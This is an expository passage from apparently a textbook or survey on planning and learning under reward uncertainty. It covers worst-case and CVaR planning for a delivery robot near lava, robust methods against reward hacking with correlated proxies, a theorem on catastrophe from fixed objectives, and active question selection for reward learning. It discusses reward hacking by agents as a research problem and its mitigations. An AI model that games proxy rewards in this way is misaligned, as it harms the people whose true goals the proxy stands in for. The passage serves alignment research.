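When the robot will learn nothing more about the reward, only the mean reward matters for planning. A robot that is certain the penalty for lava is 10 points makes the same plan as one that sees a one-in-three chance that the penalty is 30 points and otherwise expects none. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues object that planning this way ignores the uncertainty that takes so much work to compute with inverse reward design.

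After reading the operator's proxy, the delivery robot gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.438, 0.438 and 0.124. Crossing the lava then has an expected reward of $0.438 \times 10 - 0.438 \times 20 + 0.124 \times 10 \approx -3.1$, and going round has a reward of 6, so the robot goes round just by maximizing expected reward, without any special caution. If B had a probability of only 0.05, crossing would have an expected reward of 8.5 and the robot would cross. The two routes are equal when B's probability is 0.133. A robot that plans for the worst case compares −20 with 6 and goes round however improbable B is.

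If the operator's rewards already reflect her attitude to risk, as von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities do, she should want the robot to cross at 5%. The case for more caution is that the 5% may be only the builder's guess, since training on dirt and grass can't separate A from B.

### Planning for the worst case

The robot in the 2017 experiments draws a sample of weight vectors $w_1, \dots, w_n$ from its posterior. It can then pick the trajectory whose lowest score across the sample is highest:

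$$\xi^* = \arg\max_\xi \min_i w_i^\top \phi(\xi).$$

Or it can take a separate minimum at each step:

$$\xi^* = \arg\max_\xi \sum_t \min_i w_i^\top \phi(s_t).$$

The per-step version is more pessimistic, because a different weight vector can be the worst one at each step. It is also easier to plan with, since each state has a single pessimistic reward, so ordinary planning algorithms work. The minimum over a whole trajectory doesn't split into rewards for single states, so the robot needs a different method, such as linear programming.

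The per-step version avoided lava much more reliably. To see why, suppose the robot has drawn only two weight vectors. One gives lava −30 and the target 40, and the other gives lava 0 and the target 12. Each step still subtracts one point.

| Route | Score with lava −30, target 40 | Score with lava 0, target 12 | Minimum over the whole route | Sum of per-step minimums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across the lava | 8 | 10 | 8 | −20 |
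| The way round | 34 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

If the planner takes one minimum for the whole route, the robot crosses the lava. The only sampled weight vector that penalises lava also values the target highly, which offsets the penalty. A larger sample would probably include a vector with lava at −30 and the target at 12, and crossing would then score −20. The per-step version reaches −20 without such a vector, because it takes the lava penalty from one vector and the low target value from the other.

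### Why a worst case needs a reference point

Under the first weight vector in the table, crossing scores 8, which looks acceptable even though going round scores 26 points more. Worst-case planning compares totals from different reward functions, which have no common zero point. So adding the same feature values to every trajectory can change a worst-case plan, though it never changes the plan of a robot that maximises average reward.

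Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe an extreme case, in which the builder encodes the features so that one option has all zeros. That option scores 0 under every weight vector, so the robot picks it unless another option beats it under all of them. The delivery robot's three candidates show how much this matters:

| Route and reference point | Under A | Under B | Under C | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
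| Crossing, relative to the way round | 4 | −26 | 4 | −26 |
| The way round, relative to itself | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Crossing, relative to itself | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The way round, relative to crossing | −4 | 26 | −4 | −4 |

With the same rule and the same candidate reward functions, the robot goes around the lava if the route around it is the zero point, and crosses the lava if crossing is the zero point.

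The robot therefore needs a sensible reference value $c_i$ to subtract from its score under each weight vector $w_i$. The researchers compared three:

| Reference point | What the robot subtracts | What it tends to do when very unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The value of the starting state | Stay where it is |
| Training behaviour | The value of the average feature counts that the proxy produced in training | Match those feature counts |
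| All other trajectories | $\log \int_\xi \exp(w_i^\top\phi(\xi))\,d\xi$ | Choose a route that compares fairly well under every $w_i$ |

The logarithm in the last row is a smoothed version of the best available trajectory's reward. Subtracting it comes close to minimising the worst-case regret, as Lazzati and Metelli propose. For the delivery robot, the subtraction gives worst cases of about −26 for crossing and −4 for going round, which match the two regrets.

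Training behaviour worked best in a preliminary comparison on the side-effect and reward-hacking versions of Lavaland. The researchers attributed this to the similarity between the training and test maps, since a map with some lava usually has a route much like those from training. They expected the best choice to depend on the situation. In a place with no dirt paths, for example, the delivery robot would have little familiar behaviour to match.

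### The cost of caution

A worst-case planner avoids good things along with bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold. If the robot has never seen gold, its posterior includes rewards that penalise gold heavily, and the planner considers only those.

The planner's caution also depends on how many samples it draws. If B has a probability of 1%, a sample of 100 candidates contains B about 63% of the time, and a sample of 1,000 almost always does. A robot with more computing power will therefore be more cautious, even though its beliefs are the same.

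Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, argue that the right amount of caution depends on the job. A self-driving car should treat an unknown object on the road as a hazard. A vacuum cleaner that meets an unfamiliar pattern on the floor has much less to worry about, and shouldn't avoid a patch of red flooring just because it could be lava. Their method, BROIL, chooses the policy that maximises

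$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{r\sim\psi}[V^\pi_r] + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[V^\pi_r].$$

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average over the worst cases only. With $\alpha = 0.9$, it is the average over the worst tenth of the distribution. Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives the ordinary average, and lower values make the agent more cautious. For the delivery robot, the way round is worth 6 on every measure, and crossing is worth the following:

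| Probability of B | Average | Average over the worst tenth | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.438 | −3.1 | −20 | −20 |
| 0.05 | 8.5 | −5 | −20 |
| 0.01 | 9.7 | 7 | −20 |

When B has a probability of 0.05, the robot crosses only if $\lambda$ is above about 0.81. When the probability is 0.01, the robot crosses at any value of $\lambda$, while a worst-case planner still goes round.

An agent can find the BROIL policy by linear programming, which took a few hundred seconds on a laptop for problems with thousands of states. In one test, the agent decided when to replace parts in an ageing machine. Replacing parts cost more on average than neglecting them, but neglect occasionally led to very large losses. With $\lambda = 1$, the agent never replaced anything. At lower values, it replaced parts more often and gave up a little average reward for much better results in the worst 1% of cases.

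The reference point matters here too. In another test, a demonstrator had moved over white cells and avoided red ones. Even at its most cautious setting, BROIL took a shortcut through a red cell, because the white cells might also be costly. When Brown and colleagues measured each policy against the demonstrator's reward, the most cautious plan avoided red completely. According to *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021), an agent with this reference point imitates the demonstrator where it is unsure of the reward, but can still do better than the demonstrator where it is confident.

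BROIL protects only against uncertainty that the posterior contains, so it doesn't guarantee safety. It can't help if every candidate reward function is wrong about lava. Somebody also has to choose $\lambda$ and $\alpha$.

### Planning against every correlated reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, plan for the worst case without a prior or posterior. They assume the agent has a proxy and a reference policy, such as an existing controller. They also assume the proxy and the true reward have a known correlation $r$ over the states and actions the reference policy visits. The agent then plans for the worst of all the reward functions that have this correlation with the proxy.

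To see what this involves, scale the rewards so that each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. Every possible true reward is then $r$ times the proxy plus $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times a part that is uncorrelated with the proxy. In the worst case, this uncorrelated part is low wherever the new policy goes more often than the reference policy. The worst-case reward of a policy $\pi$ is therefore

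$$r\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[\tilde r] - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) - \mathbb{E}_\pi[\tilde r]^2}.$$

The $\chi^2$ term measures how much the policy's visits to states and actions differ from those of the reference policy. If the correlation $r$ is 1, the penalty disappears and the agent maximizes the proxy reward alone. As $r$ falls, the proxy reward counts for less and the penalty for departing from the reference policy grows. The correlation doesn't constrain the true reward in states the reference policy never visits, so the true reward there could be arbitrarily low. A robot should therefore avoid any area its reference policy never entered, whether it contains lava or gold.

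A second version assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, which rules out many implausible worst cases. It also shows the designer under which weights the policy would perform worst.

The tests included the traffic, pandemic, insulin and tomato simulations and a language-model task. The main comparison was with ORPO, an earlier method that also penalises departures from the reference policy but optimises a single proxy. In this table, the reference policy's reward is 0:

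| Method | Traffic: true reward | Traffic: worst case | Pandemic: true reward | Pandemic: worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 16.91 | −19,600 | −1.04 | −5,310,000 |
| Max-min | 12.70 | −268 | 1.25 | −63 |
| Linear max-min | 16.46 | −11,900 | 3.65 | −682,000 |

In the pandemic task, both new methods did better than the reference policy, while ORPO did worse. In traffic, plain max-min training earned about a quarter less true reward than ORPO but had a far better worst case. It also earned less true reward than ORPO in the tomato and language-model tasks.

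The reference policy scores exactly 0 under every reward function in the set. The max-min policies beat it on the true reward in all five tasks, but their worst cases were all below 0, so the theory doesn't guarantee that they improve on it. The linear version had positive worst cases, 0.20 in traffic and 0.65 in the pandemic, when the rewards were built from the proxy's own features. These fell to −0.12 and −0.17 when the rewards were built from the true reward's features, some of which the proxy had left out, just as a designer might forget to include lava.

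In practice, nobody knows $r$, so Liu and colleagues trained policies at several values and kept the one with the best worst case. The choice of $r$ matters a great deal. In the tomato task, on a different scale where the reference policy earned 5.96, policies trained with $r$ between 0.2 and 0.6 earned between 6.65 and 8.24. The policy trained at 0.1 earned 0.13, and those trained at 0.7 or above earned about 1 or less.

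### Discounting uncertain rewards

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, uses a simpler rule. The agent divides its estimate of an action's value by a number that grows with its uncertainty $u$:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\mu}{1 + \lambda u}, \qquad u = \alpha\sigma_m + \beta\sigma_h.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average estimate from several value networks, $\sigma_m$ is the disagreement among them, and $\sigma_h$ is the disagreement among people who rate the action. The weights $\lambda$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fixed. The method assumes that a proxy's expected error is no larger than some increasing function of $\sigma_m$ and $\sigma_h$. If the networks and raters all make the same mistake about lava, there is little disagreement to measure, so the discount doesn't help.

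The rule works as intended when values are positive. This example uses $\lambda = 2$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, as in the experiments, and counts only the spread of the knowledge state as uncertainty. If B has a probability of 0.05, crossing has a mean of 8.5 and a standard deviation of 6.5, so its score is about 1.1. The way round still scores 6, so the robot goes round.

Under this rule, uncertainty raises the score when values are negative. At the robot's actual probabilities, crossing has a mean of −3.1 and a standard deviation of 14.9, so its score is about −0.2. If the way round took 13 steps, it would be worth −1 for certain. The robot would then cross the lava, even though crossing is worse on average and far riskier. Singha proves only that the score of a non-negative estimate stays non-negative. The rule has no reference point, so its choices depend on where zero is set.

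The main test used a 10×10 grid with three traps that looked rewarding but were bad under the true reward. Over the last 100 episodes, a standard agent visited traps about 4,290 times and Singha's agent 274 times, a reduction of 93.6%. The raters were simulated, and one rater's scores were much noisier on trap cells than elsewhere, so the raters' disagreement partly marked the traps for the agent. This doesn't explain the whole effect, because in a smaller grid, disagreement among the networks alone reduced trap visits from 16 to 4. Adding the raters reduced them to about 0.

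It is less clear that the agent remained useful. In the smaller grid, its true reward averaged −4.0, compared with −19.8 for the standard agent. An agent that lost 0.1 points on each of the 40 steps and never reached a trap or the goal would also score −4.0. Training took two to three times as much computation, and Singha acknowledges that discounting can suppress useful exploration.

### Whether a fixed objective can be safe

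In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider how much a designer must tell a very capable agent before it can safely maximise a fixed reward function. The reward in their model is "consequentialist", meaning that it depends only on the outcome. The designer fixes a proxy reward before the agent knows anything about its environment. The agent then learns how the environment works and maximises the proxy.

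Performance counts as catastrophic here if it falls below a chosen threshold $V^\dagger$, which lies between the results of two robots that are ignorant in different ways. The first runs an untrained neural network, so it falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The second is superintelligent but maximises a random reward function, so it may rearrange the world into something nobody wants.

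Their main theorem gives a minimum for the information that a safe proxy $\hat r$ must contain about the true reward $r^*$:

$$I(r^*;\hat r) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p}\; d_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(V^\dagger \,\|\, \bar V + \bar\sigma/2\big), \qquad d_{\mathrm{KL}}(a\,\|\,b) = a\log_2\frac{a}{b} + (1-a)\log_2\frac{1-a}{1-b}.$$

$\bar V$ and $\bar\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the true reward when the agent maximises the best reward function that someone could choose without knowing what the designer wants. An outcome's attainability is the chance that a capable agent could bring it about, averaged over possible environments, and $p$ is the attainability of the most attainable outcome. A small $p$ raises the minimum because the designer doesn't know which safe outcomes will be possible, so the proxy has to identify roughly $1/p$ safe outcomes as a contingency plan.

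The paper suggests that describing one outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that the plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. The bound is much weaker with other plausible numbers. If $V^\dagger = 0.5$, $\bar V + \bar\sigma/2 = 0.01$ and $p$ is one in a million, the bound requires about 2.3 million bits, or under 300 kilobytes.

The theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learns one lava crossing is bad learns nothing about the next. An extension lets the agent generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes. Marklund and colleagues argue that this hardly helps, but they assume that all the outcomes in a group are equally attainable. A broad group such as "reaches the target without touching lava" is far easier to attain than any single outcome in it, and the bound shrinks accordingly.

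Where its assumptions hold, the theorem also applies to many agents that keep a knowledge state. An agent that maximises average reward and learns nothing more about the operator is maximising the fixed reward function $\bar r$. The sum of per-step minimums is also a fixed function of the trajectory, so this kind of caution doesn't remove the need for information about what the operator wants.

Limiting how strongly the agent optimises can help. The paper proves that however little information the proxy contains, some proxy and some degree of optimisation do better on average than the best uninformed policy. The agent in this proof is penalised for moving away from uninformed behaviour, much as Liu and colleagues' agent is for moving away from the reference policy. The proof doesn't show how to find the right degree of optimisation, and a tighter limit reduces what the agent can achieve.

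The designer can also keep updating the proxy while the agent works, for instance by answering the agent's questions about outcomes it is unsure of. The theorem covers only a proxy fixed in advance, so it doesn't apply here. Marklund and colleagues leave open when such updating would be enough to prevent a catastrophe.

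## Choosing which question to ask

A robot that is unsure about lava can plan cautiously or ask the operator. The operator will answer only so many questions, so the robot needs a rule for choosing which ones to ask. Most rules estimate either how much an answer would improve the robot's plan or how much it would reduce the robot's uncertainty about the reward function. A question that scores well on one measure can score badly on the other.

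### Value of information and information gain

Let $V^*_\psi$ be the expected reward of the best policy under the knowledge state $\psi$, and let $\psi_j$ be the knowledge state after answer $j$ to question $q$. The expected value of information is

$$\mathrm{EVOI}(q,\psi) = \sum_j P(j \mid q,\psi)\,V^*_{\psi_j} - V^*_\psi.$$

The sum is the reward the robot expects if it hears the answer before it plans, and $V^*_\psi$ is the reward it expects without asking. The difference is never negative, because the robot could ignore the answer and keep its old plan. It is zero if the robot would do the same thing after every answer.

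Information gain is the expected fall in entropy:

$$\mathrm{IG}(q,\psi) = H(\psi) - \sum_j P(j \mid q,\psi)\,H(\psi_j), \qquad H(\psi) = -\sum_r \psi(r)\log_2 \psi(r).$$

Entropy is 0 bits when the robot is certain of the reward function and 2 bits when four candidates are equally likely.

Adding a candidate D to the delivery robot's list shows how the two measures can give different results. Under D, the operator dislikes mud but not grass or lava. Neither deployment route has any mud. A, B, C and D each have a probability of 1/4, and we assume for now that the operator never answers wrongly. Crossing the lava is worth 10 under A, C and D and −20 under B, for an average of 2.5. Going round is worth 6 under all four, so a robot that can't ask goes round.

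| Question | Information gain (bits) | Expected reward after the answer | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you dislike lava? | 0.81 | 9 | 3 |
| Do you dislike grass? | 1.00 | 8 | 2 |
| Do you dislike mud? | 0.81 | 7 | 1 |

The grass question splits the candidates into two pairs, so it provides one bit, the most that any yes-or-no question can. But if the operator says she dislikes grass, A and B both remain, and the robot has to go round despite a 50% chance that she wouldn't mind it crossing. If she says she doesn't mind lava, the robot can't tell A, C and D apart, but it doesn't need to, because it should cross under all three. Finding out exactly which of the four candidates is true would provide 2 bits but still be worth only 3 points.

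Information gain has an equivalent form, used by Mindermann and colleagues, that is often easier to compute. It is the robot's uncertainty about the operator's answer, minus the uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew her true reward. The remaining uncertainty comes from her own mistakes. If the robot asks her to choose between two identical routes, it can't predict her answer at all, so its uncertainty is one bit. Knowing her true reward would still leave one bit, because she would choose at random whatever her reward was, so the information gain is zero. A robot that selected questions only for how unpredictable their answers were would rank this one highly.

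### Expected Myopic Gain

Expected Myopic Gain, which Cohn and colleagues introduced in 2010, estimates the value of information for an agent that plans many steps ahead. For each possible answer to a query, it compares the policy the agent would choose after receiving the answer with the policy the agent would have followed without it, evaluating both with the agent's updated knowledge.

The gain from an answer is the new plan's expected score minus the old plan's, with both calculated after the answer. Suppose B, the hypothesis that the operator dislikes lava, has a probability of 0.05, so the robot intends to cross the lava and expects 8.5 points. If she then says she dislikes lava, the robot goes round and gets 6. The answer gains it 26 points, because crossing would have scored −20. Comparing 6 with the earlier estimate of 8.5 would wrongly suggest that the answer did harm. If she says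 she doesn't mind lava, the plan stays the same and the gain is zero. The expected gain, which is also the EVOI, is therefore $0.05 \times 26 = 1.3$ points.

"Myopic" means the method ignores how one answer could help the agent choose its next question. Cohn and colleagues show that the method picks the best question if the agent can ask only one, must ask it now, and never changes its policy after using the answer.

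They tested it on a grid of nine cells. The agent started in one corner and had to reach the opposite one, without knowing the rewards of the cells. It could ask about the reward of one cell. The researchers drew many possible worlds from the agent's prior and measured how much each method's question improved the agent's reward on average:

| How the agent picked the question | Average improvement |
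|---|---|
| At random | 0.851 |
| Expected Myopic Gain | 1.23 |
| Best single question in hindsight | 1.34 |
| Best question for each world in hindsight | 4.04 |

The agent using Expected Myopic Gain asked about one of the two cells next to the start. It has to pass through at least one of them, so it can use the answer to choose which. No agent could use either hindsight method in practice, since both require knowing in advance how the questions turn out. The gap between 1.23 and 1.34 is partly luck, because several questions are equally good in expectation and the hindsight method picks whichever did best in the sample.

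The method also did well when the agent could ask two questions. In the same grid, choosing them one at a time improved the reward by 2.31, compared with 2.13 for the best fixed pair. An agent that chooses one at a time can't plan its first question to prepare for the second, but it can use the first answer to choose the second question. When the agent asked about where its actions would lead, the best fixed pair did slightly better, at 1.25 compared with 1.17.

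### Value and uncertainty compared

In 2011, Cohn and colleagues compared this approach with Active Sampling, a rule that aims only to reduce uncertainty. In their tests, the agent asked which action the operator would take in a given state. Active Sampling picks the state in which the agent is most uncertain about the operator's action, even if the agent is unlikely to reach that state or a mistake there would do little harm.

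The first test was a grid of 441 cells with two centres of reward, each of which could be good or bad, and 2,500 candidate rewards. When the agent discounted future rewards heavily, Active Sampling did about as well as asking at random, because its questions didn't favour states near the start, where the agent's decisions mattered most. Expected Myopic Gain did much better. It was also ahead when later rewards counted almost fully, with a discount factor of 0.999, because its questions were about the area where the agent would eventually settle. At 0.99, however, Active Sampling was ahead after four and five questions. This can happen because Expected Myopic Gain picks the most valuable question each time, which doesn't guarantee the most valuable sequence.

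Planning for every possible answer also makes Expected Myopic Gain slow. In a driving simulation, Active Sampling evaluated a question about 200 times faster. When choosing from a large set of random questions, Active Sampling found better ones if it had less than about three seconds, and Expected Myopic Gain found better ones if there was more time. A combined method, which used Active Sampling to rank 16 random questions and then spent the remaining time computing the value of the most promising ones, did at least as well as either method at every time limit.

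### The best question with k answers

So far, the agent has chosen from a list of questions that someone else supplied. In *Characterizing EVOI-Sufficient k-Response Query Sets in Decision Problems*, Cohn, Singh and Durfee (2014) asked which questions should be on the list. They limited only the number of possible answers, $k$, and proved that some question of the form "which of these $k$ decisions is best?" has an EVOI at least as high as that of any other question with $k$ answers. A decision can be a single action or a whole policy.

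The proof shows how to improve any other question. For each answer $j$, find the decision $u_j$ that the agent would make after hearing it. Then replace the original question with "which of $u_1, \dots, u_k$ is best?". If $V_r^u$ is the value of decision $u$ under candidate $r$, then

$$\sum_r \psi(r) \sum_j P(j \mid r)\,V_r^{u_j} \;\le\; \sum_r \psi(r)\,\max_j V_r^{u_j}.$$

The left side is the agent's expected reward when it asks the original question, after which it sometimes makes a decision that isn't the best of the $k$. The right side is its expected reward when the operator picks the best of the $k$ herself.

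The delivery robot, for example, goes round if the operator answers yes to the grass question and crosses if she answers no. The replacement question is therefore whether she would prefer it to go round or to cross, and this raises the value from 2 to 3. The grass question is about her preferences, but the robot needs to know only which route to take.

The theorem assumes the operator always identifies the best decision. But she may find it much easier to say whether she dislikes lava than to compare two complicated policies, and a question is less useful if she answers it wrongly. Cohn and colleagues left these differences between questions for future work.

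The result doesn't extend to sequences of questions. Suppose there are four decisions, any ranking of them is possible, and the agent can ask two questions with two possible answers each. A question that compares two decisions can eliminate only one, so after two such questions at least two decisions could still be the best. If the agent instead asks which of two pairs contains the best decision, and then which decision in that pair is better, it always finds the best one.

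When the agent asks a sequence of questions, it only needs to consider questions about which of $k$ sets contains the best decision, because $n$ questions with $k$ answers each can distinguish $k^n$ cases, as many as a single question with $k^n$ answers. A person would find it very hard to judge a set of arbitrary policies, so the question works better when the sets are familiar categories, such as routes that cross lava and routes that don't.

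### From policies to short trajectories

Even with a single question, the number of possible policies is enormous, so an agent can't evaluate every set of $k$ policies. The method that Zhang and colleagues published in 2017 adds policies to the question one at a time. The first is the policy with the highest average reward. Each later one maximises

$$\sum_r \psi(r)\,\max\Big(V_r^\pi - \max_{\pi' \in q} V_r^{\pi'},\ 0\Big),$$

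where $q$ contains the policies chosen so far. A new policy is credited only for candidates under which it beats everything already in the question. The agent doesn't lose anything if the policy is terrible under the others, because the operator won't pick it then.

With the four candidates A to D, the robot starts with the way round. Crossing is 4 points better under three of the candidates, so adding it as an option improves the expected reward by $\tfrac34 \times 4 = 3$ points. Crossing would lose 26 points under B, but that loss doesn't count because the operator would then choose the way round.

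The agent can find each new policy by solving a mixed-integer linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem in which some variables are yes-or-no. Here there is one such variable for each candidate reward. This avoids listing every policy, but the computation can grow very quickly with the number of candidates. Zhang and colleagues also prove that every policy in an optimal question is the best one for the average of some subset of the candidate rewards.

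The expected reward after a greedily built question is at least $1 - \left(\frac{k-1}{k}\right)^k$ of the reward after the best possible one, which is 75% for two policies and never less than 63%. This guarantee can be weak because it applies to the total reward, not to the improvement from asking. In the lava example, the best question raises the expected reward from 6 to 9, but 75% of 9 is only 6.75. If every route were worth 100 points more, the guarantee would be about 82 points, which is less than the 106 the robot could get without asking anything.

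A policy covers every state the robot might reach, which is too much for most people to compare. Zhang and colleagues therefore use the policy question $q^*_\Pi$ as a target. Among the questions that the robot could reasonably ask, it looks for

$$\arg\min_q H(q^*_\Pi \mid q),$$

the one whose answer would leave it least uncertain about how the operator would have answered the policy question. In their tests, these were questions about short trajectories that start from the same state. They assumed that the operator picks the trajectory most similar to what she would do herself, because the reward collected over a few steps may not reflect where the robot is heading.

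They compared this method with two faster rules that Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli had proposed in 2012. Under Query by Disagreement, the robot takes policies that are optimal for different candidate reward functions and shows the operator trajectories from them that are as far apart as possible. Under Expected Belief Change, it looks for the question that would change its probabilities most. In a simulated rock-collecting task, the projected policy questions were more valuable than those from either rule when the operator chose between two trajectories. The advantage was largest when the candidates differed a lot in what was at stake, and it shrank when the operator had more trajectories to choose from.

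In a driving simulation, for example, the candidates included one driver who wanted to hit other cars and several who didn't but preferred different lanes. The most valuable question was whether the driver wanted to hit the car ahead. Query by Disagreement instead compared driving in the far left lane with driving in the far right lane, because those trajectories were the furthest apart.

When the robot can ask many questions, rules that reduce uncertainty more broadly can be better. Suppose there are 16 equally likely candidates, each with its own best route. Four yes-or-no questions identify the right one if each rules out half of the remaining candidates. Zhang and colleagues found that Expected Belief Change behaved much like this search, and that it could overtake their method when the robot could ask enough questions.

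### Asking about reward functions

In active inverse reward design, a 2018 method from Mindermann and colleagues, the agent limits which reward functions the operator can choose from. She therefore has to compare suboptimal behaviours, which she never has to do in ordinary inverse reward design.

In the flight example, Alice forgot to penalise overnight flights. The active version can ask her to choose between two reward functions that both ignore stops. With one, the software would buy the $6 overnight flight, and with the other, the $8 daytime flight. She would rather have the $7 nonstop flight than either, but she prefers the $8 flight to the $6 one, so the software learns that she would pay more to avoid flying overnight. Questions about her favourite flight on that list could not have revealed this, because she would always choose the $7 one.

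If an operator who never makes mistakes is asked to pick the best of ten proxy reward functions, there are at most ten possible answers. Comparing the functions in pairs can reveal their full ranking, which is one of about 3.6 million possible rankings. Small sets also make the update much easier to compute, because the normalising constant sums over only the functions in the set.

The agent builds each set greedily, adding the reward function that most increases the information gain. It draws from a pool of 100 reward functions and works out beforehand how it would behave under each, so it doesn't have to plan while the operator waits. The operator can answer by looking at the resulting behaviour, without understanding the weights.

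In another version, the operator adjusts a few weights while the agent holds the rest fixed. Alice might move a slider for the overnight penalty and watch which flight the software picks. The agent chooses which weights she can change and sets the values of the others. This lets her choose among many reward functions at once, but finding such a question takes more computation.

Mindermann and colleagues tested both versions with a simulated operator who sometimes made mistakes. One task was choosing among 100 flights with 20 features each, and the other was moving around a grid towards warm objects and away from cold ones. They measured regret in 100 new environments after each of 20 questions. Even randomly chosen small sets led to less regret than full inverse reward design after as few as five questions. Larger sets were better for the first question, because the agent could quickly learn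 roughly what the operator wanted. Small sets became useful later, when the agent needed particular comparisons between inferior options.

Choosing the sets actively reduced regret much further, and the greedy method did as well as a search through 10,000 random sets. Questions with one adjustable weight also worked well. In many runs, the agent recovered the true reward completely.

These experiments had no human participants and assumed that the operator answers large and small questions equally reliably. People may find it hard to compare two unfamiliar reward functions, particularly if each leads to behaviour that is better in some ways and worse in others.

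### Proposing an environment

None of these questions can reveal anything about lava if the environment has none. Assisted Robust Reward Design, He and Dragan's method, avoids this limit by asking the designer about new environments. Suppose the delivery robot has ruled out C and considers A and B equally likely. Asking about another map of dirt and grass would provide no information, while asking about a map on which the designer has to send the robot either across lava or around it would provide about 0.93 bits with $\beta = 1$.

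He and Dragan would ideally choose the environments that lead to the highest reward after deployment, but the robot can't compute this because it doesn't know where it will be deployed. They use information gain instead, since a robot that learns the true reward exactly can plan well anywhere. To keep the computation manageable, the robot looks only one environment ahead. It also assumes that the designer will respond with her true reward function, although a real designer will usually write something less accurate.

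A simpler approach, common in industry, is to look for environments where the robot breaks the most rules. But this would have overlooked some of the environments that robotics experts in the driving study rated as the clearest failures, because the car broke no rules in them. In several, it narrowly missed another vehicle.

Choosing environments with the most traffic nearby tended to produce similar scenes, most of which the designer's earlier reward functions already handled.

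### Comparing trajectories without learning the whole reward

Sadigh and colleagues (2017) had a simulated car generate pairs of trajectories for a person to compare. They chose each pair by volume removal, a rule that favours pairs for which either answer would rule out a large part of the space of possible weights. But the rule also gives a high score to a pair of identical trajectories. Each answer to such a pair has a probability of one half whatever the true weights are, so either answer halves the probability of every candidate set of weights. The rule counts this as removing half of the volume, even though rescaling restores the original probabilities. Later researchers replaced volume removal with information gain, which is zero for identical trajectories and favours comparisons that people can answer reliably.

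An agent that chooses questions by information gain can still ask about parts of the reward that don't affect its plan. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot that collects food for someone and has time for only four steps. The two policies that could be best both collect a cherry, and neither can reach a pear, so the robot needs to know only how much the person likes the apple and the corn. It can finish after two questions, while a method that learns about every food equally would need four.

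Their method finds such questions in three steps:

1. The agent draws several reward functions from its knowledge state and works out a good policy for each.
2. It picks the two policies whose difference in reward it is most uncertain about.
3. It asks the question with the highest information gain about that difference.

For the delivery robot with four candidates, the two policies are crossing and going round. The lava question provides 0.81 bits about the difference between them, the grass question 0.31 bits and the mud question 0.12 bits. Ranking the questions by these figures gives the same order as ranking them by value of information, and the agent doesn't have to plan again for each possible answer.

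The method's advantage was clearest when a simulated robot had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. The robots were a three-part swimmer and a four-legged "ant". They learned from ratings of short clips, and a simulated expert supplied the ratings. This table gives the regret after 20 questions:

| How the agent chose its questions | Swimmer | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 11.8 | 15 |
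| Information gain about the whole reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| Information Directed Reward Learning | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| The same, with candidate policies computed only once | 7.6 | 12 |

In the corridor, choosing questions by ordinary information gain worked no better than choosing them at random, because the questions covered its whole length. The directed method first asked about clips near the starting position, then about clips from further along as the robot learned to travel further. It led to better policies, though not necessarily to a more accurate reward function overall.

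The method learned faster on average in standard movement tasks, with neural networks and 1,400 comparisons. It was clearly better in some tasks but worse than random questions in a few. In a simple driving task, it was only slightly better than ordinary information gain. It also needs much more computation. A corridor run took about 40 hours, compared with two or three for the simpler rules.

Lindner and colleagues point out that their method is designed to find a good policy in one environment, so the reward function it learns may not work well elsewhere. For example, a delivery robot trained on dirt and grass would have no reason to ask about lava if none of its plausible policies led it to any.

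### Asking about near-ties

Developers of language models often want a reward function that ranks every pair of replies correctly, because they will use it to train a model or choose among many replies. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, study how to learn such a function from as few human comparisons as possible. They assume that the reward is linear in known features and that no pair is tied.

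For each pair of replies, their method estimates the difference in reward and a confidence interval around it. If the whole interval lies above or below zero, the method already knows which reply people prefer. Suppose the estimated difference is 3 for one pair, give or take 2, and 0.2 for another, give or take 0.5. A rule that looks for the widest interval would ask about the first pair, even though its sign is settled. Zhao and Jun's simpler algorithm asks about the pair with the largest

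$$\text{width of the interval on either side} - |\text{estimated difference}|,$$

which is −1 for the first pair and 0.3 for the second. It therefore asks about the second.

This can save many questions. Suppose there are $d$ unrelated pairs, and the preference is clear in all but one, where the difference is a small $\epsilon$. A standard rule that shrinks every interval equally needs a number of comparisons proportional to $d/\epsilon^2$, while the new rule needs about $d + 1/\epsilon^2$. With $d = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the standard rule needs 10,000 comparisons and the new rule needs 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

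Zhao and Jun prove an upper bound on the number of comparisons that a second, more elaborate algorithm needs, which depends on how close the pairs really are. They also prove a lower bound for any method that is correct with high probability. The main term of the upper bound matches the lower bound up to logarithms and a factor that depends on the largest difference in reward. If no difference exceeds 4 points, that factor is about 7 times a fixed constant. To make the proof work, the algorithm ends by repeating all the questions from its main phase and using only the new answers, because the statistical guarantee doesn't hold for questions chosen in response to earlier answers.

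The simpler algorithm was tested on comparisons of chatbot replies collected by Anthropic, using fixed features from a small language model. Averaged over 50 runs, it predicted people's preferences more accurately than all five alternatives. In a second test, the learned rewards were used to pick the best of eight replies to new prompts, with two other reward models as judges. The simpler algorithm again did better than every alternative, but some of the differences could have been due to chance.

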